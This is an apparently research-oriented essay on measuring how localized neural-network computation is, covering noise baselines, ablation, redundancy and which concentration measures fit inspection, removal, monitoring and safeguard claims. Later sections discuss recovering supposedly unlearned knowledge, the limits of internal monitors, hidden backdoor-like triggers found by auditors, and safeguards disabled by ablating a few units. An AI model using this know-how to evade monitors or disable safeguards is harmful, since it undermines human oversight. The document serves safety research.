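An ablation effect is an average over a limited number of inputs, so a head with no real effect still gets a small positive or negative score. Taking absolute values turns these errors into contributions of unequal size. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread for every head, a long list of their absolute values has a Gini index of 0.414.

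To derive this, let X and Y be the independent errors of two heads, each with a standard deviation of 1. Let a be the average of |X|, s the average of the smaller of |X| and |Y|, and d the average absolute difference between |X| and |Y|. In a long list, the Gini index is d / (2a).

1. The difference between |X| and |Y| always equals the smaller of |X − Y| and |X + Y|.
2. X − Y and X + Y are also independent Gaussian values, but √2 times as spread out, so d = √2 × s.
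3. |X| + |Y| is twice the smaller value plus the difference, so 2a = 2s + d.
4. Replacing s with d/√2 gives 2a = d × (√2 + 1), so the index is 1/(√2 + 1) = √2 − 1 = 0.414.

SciPy's *HalfNormal Distribution*, a reference page for a statistics library, gives a, the average of X, as √(2/π), or 0.80. The average of X² is 1, so the effective number from squared shares is a² × n, which is 2n/π, or 64 percent of the units. The effective number from entropy is 75 percent. The largest tenth of the units hold 26 percent of the total, and it takes the largest half to reach 80 percent.

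These values depend on how the author treats the signs and sizes of the effects:

| Treatment of pure noise | Gini index | Effective number, from squared shares |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0.41 | 64% of units |
| Squared values | 0.64 | 33% of units |
| Positive parts, the rest set to zero | 0.71 | 32% of units |

The last two indices exceed 0.6, the threshold above which Huang and Hahn call a Gini index good. Their list of eleven subspace effects had a raw index of 0.46. The absolute values of noise in a list that short have an average index of about 0.38, so the index alone would not rule out noise. The index for noise can also exceed 0.41 without squaring if some heads have noisier scores than others. If the errors of half the heads are three times as large as those of the other half, the index is 0.50.

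Noise also distorts the index when there is a real effect, and can make an even computation look concentrated or a concentrated one look more even. Suppose 100 heads each contribute exactly 1 percent, and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The index is then about 0.38, although the true value is 0. The same errors lower the index of model B from 0.80 to 0.55, because its 80 idle heads now seem to contribute.

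Using more inputs reduces the noise, but slowly. For the 100 equal heads, four times as many inputs would halve the errors and lower the index to 0.27, and sixteen times as many would lower it to 0.14. If the index keeps changing as you add inputs, noise is still affecting it.

### Sorting and the largest share

Picking out the largest contributor in each run biases the top share upward. Suppose two training runs give four heads shares of [30, 20, 25, 25] and [20, 30, 25, 25] percent. Averaging each head across the runs gives 25 percent for all four. Sorting each list before averaging gives a top share of 30 percent.

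Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads to add 7 to three-digit numbers, and repeated the training five times. Head numbering is arbitrary, so a dominant head may be head 1 in one run and head 3 in the next, and averaging by head number would hide it. They therefore ranked the heads within each run by the size of their direct contribution to the score of the correct digit.

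One experiment compared a standard MLP block of 256 neurons, a narrow one of 64, and a mixture of four 64-neuron experts that uses one expert per token. An even split would give the top head a share of 0.25. At the tens and hundreds digits, its share was 0.29 with the standard block, 0.57 with the narrow one and 0.63 with the experts. It was also 0.63 when the choice of expert was random and fixed before training.

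An even split of 0.25 is too low a baseline for the largest share in a sorted list. If the four contributions were absolute Gaussian noise, the largest would average 0.47 of the total. If Smithline and Mascioli ranked the heads by their totals over all digits, sorting would inflate the top share less at any one digit, but the right baseline would still be between 0.25 and 0.47. The values of 0.57 and 0.63 are above this range, though by less than a comparison with 0.25 suggests. The standard model's 0.29 is near the bottom of the range, so its heads contribute quite evenly.

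The difference between the models is more convincing than any single share, because every model went through the same sorting. It also fits a separate test in which Smithline and Mascioli ablated the MLP block. The standard model then got 12 percent of digits right, the narrow one 24 percent and the one with experts 44 percent, so attention contributed more in the models with a dominant head. The pattern does not hold for the final carry digit, where one head already dominates in the standard model.

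An author can avoid most of the bias within a single model by choosing the top head on one half of the inputs and measuring its share on the other half. With four heads of pure noise, the measured share would then average 25 percent instead of 47. A head that really dominates would still have the largest share.

### Random groupings

Part of a concentration figure may come from how a researcher groups smaller units into larger ones. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, tested for this in a vision transformer that classifies images. They added up the contributions of the hidden dimensions in each of 12 attention heads and calculated the Hoyer index of the 12 totals. Then they randomly assigned the same dimensions to 12 groups and calculated the index again.

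The real heads scored only slightly higher than the random groups, and the gap was well within the variation across the dataset. Melander and colleagues concluded that the heads are minimally specialized, with the dimensions that matter spread across them. The random groups were needed as a baseline because the Hoyer index of 12 values of pure noise averages 0.26, not zero.

The conclusion may be slightly too strong, because a small average difference can be real even if the index varies more than that from one image to the next. A more sensitive test would compare the real heads with the random groups on each image, then average the differences.

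The same control works for layers. Suppose models A and B each have ten layers of ten heads. In A, the layer with the dominant head holds 64 percent of the total, but it would do so however the heads were assigned to layers, so this figure adds nothing to the head scores. In B, suppose all twenty active heads are in two layers. The effective number of layers is then 2, whereas random assignments would give about seven, so B's active heads do cluster by layer.

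### Shuffled text

A concentration figure may also reflect something that happens in any trained network, whether or not it has learned the behaviour. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (Yang and Li, 2026) measured the fraction of a text's tokens needed to account for a set share of a model's attention weight (the number to x%, divided by n). In a small language model trained on real books, the median fraction fell from 0.67 to 0.30 during training, while next-token accuracy rose to 0.41.

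Yang and Li then trained the same kind of model on shuffled text, which has no order to learn. Its accuracy stayed near the chance level of 0.05, but its fraction also fell. Attention can therefore become more concentrated without the model learning anything useful, and they treat the fall as meaningful only alongside the rise in accuracy.

In a second experiment, a head counted as sparse if at most a tenth of the tokens held 90 percent of its attention. By the end of training on real text, about 93 percent of heads were sparse in one architecture and 75 percent in another. Models trained on random bytes also had some sparse heads, but fewer. That difference is better evidence that the data affects sparsity than either figure alone.

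They also calculated what random attention scores would produce. If the scores before softmax are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the top 61 percent or so of tokens hold 90 percent of the weight. Softmax is not scale invariant, so this fraction depends on the spread of the scores. For a standard deviation of 1.8, the same formula gives only 30 percent. A low fraction may therefore mean only that the scores have become larger.

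### Three controls to report

An author could report these controls beside any concentration figure:

- **Resampling.** Draw the inputs again with replacement, recalculate every contribution and the index, and give the range over many draws. This shows how stable the figure is, but doesn't remove the bias from noise. For the 100 equal heads above, the resampled indices would all be well above the true value of 0.
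- **A random grouping.** Keep the group sizes, assign the smaller units to groups at random, and report where the real index falls among the random ones.
- **A shuffled control.** Repeat the analysis on shuffled text. If the effects come from pairs of inputs, another option is to flip the sign of all the heads' effects on a random half of the pairs before averaging. Real effects then mostly cancel, but each head keeps roughly its own level of noise, so the result is a noise value suited to that dataset.

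### Redundant and jointly necessary units

None of these controls detects interactions between units. Suppose a behaviour depends on two heads. If they are redundant, ablating one does nothing, and ablating both destroys the behaviour. Single ablations then give effects of [0, 0], which can't be converted to shares because they sum to zero. If both heads are necessary, ablating either one destroys the behaviour, so single ablations give [1, 1], which adds up to twice the behaviour.

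Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve the problem of totals. To compute them, we start with both heads ablated, restore them one at a time, and credit each head with the improvement it brings. A head's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. If the heads are redundant, the first one restored gets 1 and the second gets 0, and if they are jointly necessary, these credits are reversed. Each head comes first in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value is one half in both cases.

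The two lists are identical, so every index has the same value for both. The Gini index is 0 and the effective number is 2, whether the behaviour survives the loss of either head or depends on both. Two heads that each independently supply half of the behaviour also give the same index values.

Circuit analysts have known about this problem since at least 2022, when Wang and colleagues described backup heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Some heads copy the right name to the output, and when the researchers ablated those, backup heads copied it instead. Ablating one head at a time understates the importance of both groups, because the backups compensate when a main head is removed, and removing a backup changes little while the main heads still work.

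Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, separate the cases by running two tests on each connection between components. The first replaces the connection's value in a normal run with its value from a contrasting sentence. The second restores its normal value in a run on the contrasting sentence. For two connections of equal importance, the results would be:

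| Relation | Effect of removing one | Effect of restoring one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Independent | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Jointly necessary | 1 | 0 | ½ |

With two units, the Shapley value is the average of the other two columns, which removes the difference between the cases. Reporting both columns would preserve that difference.

They checked their classification on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two connections classed as jointly necessary did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one redundant connection did little damage, and removing two independent connections did much more damage than removing one. The redundant connections almost always came from components with the same function, and the jointly necessary ones typically from components with different functions.

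Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method misclassifies some independent connections when one test selects many more connections than the other, so they kept the number each test selected about equal. Real units may also be only partly redundant.

The interchangeable routes that Makou and colleagues found are a form of redundancy. When a search removes connections one by one, the order of removal determines which of two redundant connections remains. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC 30 times on the Mary-and-John task, keeping 1,000 connections each time. On average, the circuits differed from one another by about 22 more connections when the search used only the first test than when it used both. Faithfulness was about the same either way, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem.

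Another approach is to ablate components in pairs and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. *Pruning as a Lens*, a 2026 study of vision transformers, does this for attention heads and finds that the joint damage is greater than the sum for some pairs and smaller for others. *Gotta Catch them all*, a 2026 study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), divides the joint effect by the sum and calls pairs synergistic if the ratio is above 1 and redundant if it is below 1. These labels describe the effects of ablation correctly but are misleading about how the heads work together. Two heads that back each other up are labeled synergistic, because ablating either one alone does little damage and the ratio is therefore above 1. Two heads that are jointly necessary have a ratio of one half and are labeled redundant, because ablating either one does as much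 damage as ablating both.

Testing every pair takes 4,950 ablations for 100 heads, and testing every group of three takes 161,700. Larger groups quickly become impractical.

### Joint ablation curves

A cheaper check is to ablate the top head, then the top two, then the top three, and plot the damage at each step. A second curve starts with everything ablated and restores the heads. Suppose that model B's twenty active heads no longer all work independently, but that each still has a Shapley value of 5 percent:

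| How B's active heads work | Effect of ablating one | Fewest heads to destroy 80% | Fewest heads to restore 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5% | 16 | 16 |
| Ten redundant pairs | 0% | 16 | 8 |
| Ten jointly necessary pairs | 10% | 8 | 16 |

The Gini index of the Shapley values is 0.80 in every row. The two counts differ whenever the heads interact, so an author who reports a "number to 80%" should say which count it is.

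A curve may be steep even when the model rarely got the task right to begin with. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a 2026 study of attention heads, Pythia 1B continued repeated sequences with only 4.05 percent accuracy before ablation. Ablating three heads reduced accuracy to 0.25 percent, six to 0.05 percent and eleven to 0, which are reductions of 94, 99 and 100 percent. The accuracy figures are all multiples of 0.05 percent, which would fit a test of 2,000 sequences. If the test was that size, the difference between ablating six heads and eleven is one correct answer.

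The choice of score also matters. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a 2026 comparison of three models, includes a task in which the right answer is larger than a number in the prompt. Ablating the five heads specific to this task lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy by 68.6 percentage points. Ablating the corresponding heads in OLMo 1B lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points but reduced the logit difference by 1.98, so a curve based on accuracy would have shown little of the effect.

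Joint ablation also needs a control, since removing many heads at once can damage almost any behaviour. *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, a 2026 study of groups of heads, compares each group with random sets of heads. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads destroyed 97.1 percent of the measured behaviour, while ablating a random set of the same size from the remaining heads destroyed 2.9 percent. In GPT-Neo, however, ablating random sets destroyed 63.5 percent when they were matched for size and 97.1 percent when they were matched for layer. If ablating the chosen group had no larger effect than that, the result would show little about that group.

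#### The order of ablation

Researchers usually ablate heads in a greedy order, starting with the most damaging. This can miss redundant heads. Suppose two redundant heads supply 90 percent of a behaviour and ten independent heads supply 1 percent each. Ablating either redundant head alone does nothing, so the greedy order removes the ten minor heads first and needs twelve ablations to destroy 80 percent of the behaviour, when ablating the two redundant heads would have been enough. Scoring the heads again after every step doesn't help, because each redundant head has no effect until the other is gone. The restoring curve does reveal them, since restoring either one brings back 90 percent of the behaviour.

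A greedy count is therefore an upper limit. Venkatesh argues that the greedy order did not produce the Qwen2.5 result on the Mary-and-John task, because ablating the top head alone did about as much damage as ablating the full sequence. This is right for Qwen2.5, since no other order could lower a count of one. But the argument does not extend to Pythia, whose larger counts might fall with a better choice of heads. If Pythia has more redundancy, the greedy order would exaggerate the difference between the families.

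#### Damage above 100 percent

In the same test, ablating one head did 137.5 percent damage in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 175.3 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Damage is the drop in logit difference divided by its original value, and it passes 100 percent when the model starts to favour the wrong name. A figure above 100 percent cannot be a share of the behaviour. If the effects in Qwen2.5-1.5B added up to 100 percent, those of all the other heads would have to total −75.3 percent.

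The excess could come from other heads that push the output toward the wrong name, or from zeroing a head whose typical output later layers rely on. Replacing the head's output with its average instead of zero would help distinguish the two. Capping the damage at 100 percent would hide the excess and make the top head look like the whole circuit. A better option is to plot the logit difference itself and mark its values for the intact model and for the model with every head ablated on the same axis.

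## Which properties matter for which safety claim

A concentration figure that passes every check for noise and redundancy can still be the wrong one for a safety claim. A researcher may claim that a mechanism is small enough to inspect, that removing certain units removes a capability, that a monitor on certain units will catch a behaviour, or that a safeguard does not depend on a few units. These claims need measures with different properties, so whether model A or model B counts as more localized depends on the claim.

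### Small enough to inspect

Someone who plans to read a mechanism unit by unit needs to know how many units to read. The measure should exclude inert units, which don't need to be read, and include small contributors, because some of them may matter. The number of units needed to reach a high percentage of the total contribution meets both requirements. At 95 percent, it is 88 heads for model A, which has one dominant head, and 19 for model B, which has twenty equal heads.

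The Gini index also ranks B as more concentrated, but only because B has 80 idle heads. If we delete those heads, B's index falls from 0.80 to 0, although an inspector still has to read the same 20 heads. If we add 900 idle heads to A, its index rises from 0.59 to 0.96, and the inspector still has to read 88 heads to cover 95 percent.

Inert units don't change an effective number, but the number can leave out much of the tail. A's top 12 heads hold only 64 percent of the total, although its effective number from entropy is 12.3. That number makes A look like an easier job than B, whose effective number is 20.

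If some heads back up others, counting heads by restoring them leaves out the backups, which an inspector would also have to examine. Reporting the larger of the restoring and ablating counts is therefore safer.

How much work it takes to inspect a given number of components depends on what counts as a component. Li and Subramani looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks that Llama-3.2-3B uses in all six of their tasks, which range from addition to science questions. They found 17, but 14 of those are MLP blocks, which together contain about 115,000 neurons.

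Conversely, a few hundred neurons may be manageable if each is easy to read. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so they conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

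A Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), says that deleting a fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. Fully explaining how the model recalls a fact might involve more neurons, since an answer can fail before every contributing neuron is gone. Even so, a few hundred is far fewer than the 286,000 neurons per token that inneratom-ai found the largest Gemma 3 model needs for its predictions as a whole. Whether a mechanism is small enough to inspect therefore also depends on how narrowly the author defines the behaviour.

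The claim fails if the count keeps rising as researchers add new kinds of input, because they have then read only part of the mechanism. It also fails if people who have read the units cannot predict the effect of changing one.

### Removing the units removes the capability

A safety claim about removing units depends on what the model can still do afterward, which the completeness ratio measures directly. An index calculated from a list of contributions cannot replace this ratio, because backup units may start to contribute only after the main units have been removed.

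The top-1 share is irrelevant to this claim. Suppose that models A and B both start with a logit difference of 4.0 between the right name and the wrong one. Removing A's top head cuts the difference by 60 percent, to 1.6, so the right name is still about five times as likely as the wrong one (e^1.6 is 4.95). Removing A's top twenty heads cuts it to 1.3, and the right name is still 3.6 times as likely. Removing B's twenty active heads cuts it to zero. The behaviour is therefore harder to remove from A, even though A's top-1 share is twelve times B's.

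Experiments on unlearning, further training meant to make a model forget something, show that a low test score can be misleading. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The usual test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions with four options each. According to 凤凰网, some of the unlearned models scored close to 25 percent, which is what guessing would give.

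Shone and Dunlap then dropped the option letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. They conclude that most methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

Rewording the questions can be enough to recover information that a model seemed to have forgotten. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study at Microsoft in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten certain facts. By altering the questions and using strategic prompts, the researchers recovered those facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten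 Facts* (2026). That is the highest rate they reached, so it does not show how well the average method worked.

Retraining is a harder test, because someone with access to a model's weights can train it further. In an experiment published in 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models should have lost, then tested them on different facts that no one could infer from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning. The test had to use different facts because a model could simply have learned the retraining facts again.

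Removing a component can also damage knowledge or abilities that were meant to stay. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the question of who wrote the Gospel of John. Disabling it to remove knowledge about hacking could damage knowledge about the Bible. Li and Subramani could remove a task's own components fairly cleanly for only one task, addition. Ablating the heads and blocks found only in the addition circuit removed 95 percent of accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the components exclusive to a task damaged other tasks about as much as that task, or more.

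What remains after an intervention also needs a careful definition. 凤凰网 reports that when Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. Borges fits the remaining clues, since he was also a major Latin American writer. A test that checks only for the right name would count this as complete removal, although the model clearly retains some information about the book.

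Recovering the capability by any of these routes refutes the claim. For retraining, a fair baseline is a model that never had the capability. If the edited model relearns the capability from much less data than the baseline needs to learn it, the removal was incomplete.

### A monitor on these units will catch the behaviour

Interest in monitoring models' internal activity has grown because their written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned that models now do more of their thinking without putting it into words. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

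A monitor on a fixed set of units works only if those units take part every time the behaviour occurs. The units must also be specific to the behaviour, or the monitor will raise false alarms. Indices calculated from averaged contributions measure neither property.

Li and Subramani tested both in models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples per task. For each example, they kept the highest-scoring 10 percent of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that recur in at least half of the examples. They measured consistency by reuse, the fraction of a typical example's circuit that the task's circuit covers.

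To measure specificity, they set the units in a task's circuit to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on 200 new examples of that task. They then did the same with the circuits of the other five tasks:

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating another task's circuit

A gap near zero means that the task's own circuit matters no more to it than the circuits of other tasks.

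| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Heads and blocks were consistent but not specific, whereas neurons were fairly specific but not consistent. The contrast remained when Li and Subramani replaced the units' outputs with averages instead of zeros, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

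Requiring units to appear in at least half of the examples is also lenient for a monitor that should not miss cases. With integrated gradients, average reuse of heads and blocks fell to 38.5 percent when a unit had to appear in every example. Reuse of neurons was effectively zero once a unit had to appear in 85 percent of the examples.

Li and Subramani tested features from a separately trained network in only one model, Gemma-2-2B, and the features did not solve the problem there. They were about as specific as neurons, and their average reuse was higher, at 17.3 percent compared with 9.4 percent for neurons.

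Li and Subramani's result for the Mary-and-John task shows that units can recur across examples without being needed for the right answer. In Gemma-2-2B, 256 features appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits, but ablating all of them left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each example's own top 10 percent of features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A monitor on the recurring features would therefore detect sentences of this type but not show how the model chooses the name.

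Monitoring could still work despite the study's results. The neurons that recur are a small part of each circuit, but ablating them reduced accuracy more than ablating random neurons did, by a margin of about half the original accuracy. Some of the variation between examples may come from the search method, as Makou and colleagues found for interchangeable routes. Li and Subramani also measured the effects of ablation, whereas a monitor reads activity. An MLP block that every task needs may still produce different patterns of activity for different tasks, which a trained classifier could tell apart. Li and Subramani acknowledge that their results apply less directly to methods that work with directions in a model's activity than to methods that work with whole components.

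Testing the monitor itself is more direct. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Neurons can also help an investigator who doesn't know which ones to watch. Shone and Dunlap asked an AI auditor to identify hidden behaviours in 58 fine-tuned models. 凤凰网 reports that it succeeded in 40 percent of audits when it could see only the models' outputs. The rate was 61 percent when it could also push each model further in the direction that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75 percent when it had neuron readings as well. One model would discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027, which none of the audit prompts mentioned. The auditor with neuron readings identified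 that behaviour in all three attempts. These results are good evidence that neuron readings are useful, but they don't support a claim that a small fixed set of neurons would catch every behaviour.

The averaged shares for models A and B don't determine how often a monitor on one head would detect anything. A's top head may contribute on every input or on only 60 percent of them, and one of B's active heads may contribute on every input or on only 5 percent.

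The claim fails if the behaviour sometimes occurs while the monitored units are inactive, or if the monitor often raises alarms on unrelated text. Li and Subramani found that reuse in OLMo-2-1B was highest early in training and then declined, so researchers may need to repeat these tests after training a model further.

### The safeguard does not hang on a few units

For a safeguard, such as a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, low concentration is better. The measure has to respond strongly to the largest contributors, because losing one or two of them might be enough to disable the safeguard. The top-1 share and the effective number from squared shares both do this. If models A and B were safeguards, A would clearly be more fragile, with a top-1 share of 60 percent compared with 5 percent for B, and an effective number of 2.8 compared with 20.

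The measures that suit inspection give the wrong answer here. A needs 88 heads to reach 95 percent, compared with 19 for B, so it looks much more spread out. A is also less concentrated by the Gini index. Anyone who used either measure would conclude that A is the sturdier safeguard, although losing a single head would reduce its strength by more than half.

How much loss a safeguard can tolerate also matters. If it fails after losing half of its strength, disabling it takes one ablation in A and ten in B. But if it keeps working until it has lost 80 percent, disabling it takes 51 ablations in A and 16 in B, so A's safeguard is harder to disable. The percentage should therefore come from tests of when the safeguard fails.

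Concentrated safeguards are generally fragile, since any change that disturbs the few units they depend on can disable them. Further training or compression could do this by accident. Unlearning can have this weakness too. 凤凰网 reports that in several of the unlearned models, the suppression of some answers depended on a small number of neurons.

*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, a 2026 paper, studied a classifier that detects prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a text so that a model will follow them. This safeguard was concentrated in a few attention heads that dominated the contributions, and ablating the heads that contributed most reduced the classifier's performance. But a large contribution did not always distinguish attacks from harmless text. In the first layer, the same head dominated for both, whether or not the classifier was right. Some heads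 also pushed towards the "injection" label and others towards "benign", so the effect of losing a head depends on the direction of its contribution as well as the size.

A low top-1 share does not prove that a safeguard is robust, because several units may fail together, as query heads that share one set of keys and values would. Finding one small set of units whose joint removal disables the safeguard refutes the claim of robustness, but no practical search can rule out every such set. A model with 100 heads has about 75 million possible sets of five.

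### Models A and B under the four claims

| Claim | Measure | Model A | Model B | More localized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small enough to inspect | Heads needed to reach 95% | 88 | 19 | B |
| Removing the units removes the capability | Behaviour left after removing the top 20 heads | 32% | 0% | B |
| A monitor will catch the behaviour | Inputs on which one monitored head contributes | 60% or 100% | 5% or 100% | Unknown |
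| The safeguard does not hang on a few units | Largest share | 60% | 5% | A |

Which model is more localized depends on the purpose. B is easier to inspect, and the behaviour is easier to remove from it, yet it depends less on any one head. These results are compatible because the effort of inspection depends mostly on the tail of the list, while fragility depends mostly on the top. A team that wanted a safeguard to be both readable and robust would prefer one like B, but couldn't express that preference with a single concentration score.

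The removal result assumes that effects are additive and that nobody retrains the model. The lists for A and B don't show whether the remaining heads could relearn the behaviour.

### One standard index or one for each claim

A standard index makes papers easier to compare and prevents authors from calculating a dozen measures and reporting the one that makes their circuit look most localized. It works well if the aim is to compare methods and the lists being compared cover the same units. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* uses the Gini index as one of several criteria for scoring six attribution methods. All six score the same units in a model's final layer, so differences in list length cannot affect the comparison.

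Convenience of scale, which led Buratti and colleagues to choose the Gini index, has no bearing on whether the index suits a safety claim.

A general measure of concentration can be a poor substitute for a measure of a more specific property. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares methods for showing which pixels influenced an image classifier, and examines whether several measures of concentration, including the Gini index, could serve as measures of noise. The measures disagreed with one another, and none ranked the methods in order of noise. They also depend only on the distribution of the values, not on which pixels have them, so a map concentrated on the object can score the same as one concentrated on a few noisy pixels. Similarly, if we swapped the contributions of a relevant head and an irrelevant one in a circuit, every index in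 this section's comparison of A and B would stay the same.

Results reported with a standard index are also less comparable than they seem. Two papers can use the same index but differ in their units, attribution methods and treatment of negative effects, all of which can change the result. The most popular candidate, the Gini index, depends on the share of units involved, but none of the four claims is about a share.

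Authors should therefore choose a measure that suits their safety claim. They can address the legitimate worry about selective reporting by choosing it before they see the results. They can also publish the full sorted list of contributions, from which readers can calculate the Gini index or any other measure. The list makes papers easier to compare than a single standard figure would, but claims about removal and monitoring still need their own experiments.

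### Properties and reporting

The table lists what each claim requires of the evidence.

| Property | Inspection | Removal | Monitoring | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by inert units | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Covers small contributors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Responds strongly to the largest contributors | no | no | no | yes |
| Tests units jointly | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Tests the model after retraining | no | yes | no | if others can retrain it |
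| Checks that the same units matter on each input | no | yes | yes | no |
| Checks that the units are specific to the behaviour | no | if other abilities must survive | yes | no |

Besides the choices behind the list of contributions and the controls for noise, a paper should report:

- the safety claim, the measure chosen for it, and the result that would refute it, all fixed before the analysis;
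- the number of units and the full sorted list of contributions, or the top-k share at every k;
- the damage from ablating the top units jointly, and the behaviour that returns when only those units work;
- for removal, what remains under reworded questions, when comparing answer probabilities, and after retraining;
- for monitoring, how often the same units recur across inputs, and how much they matter to other tasks;
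- for a safeguard, the largest share, the loss at which the safeguard fails, and the smallest set of units found to disable it.
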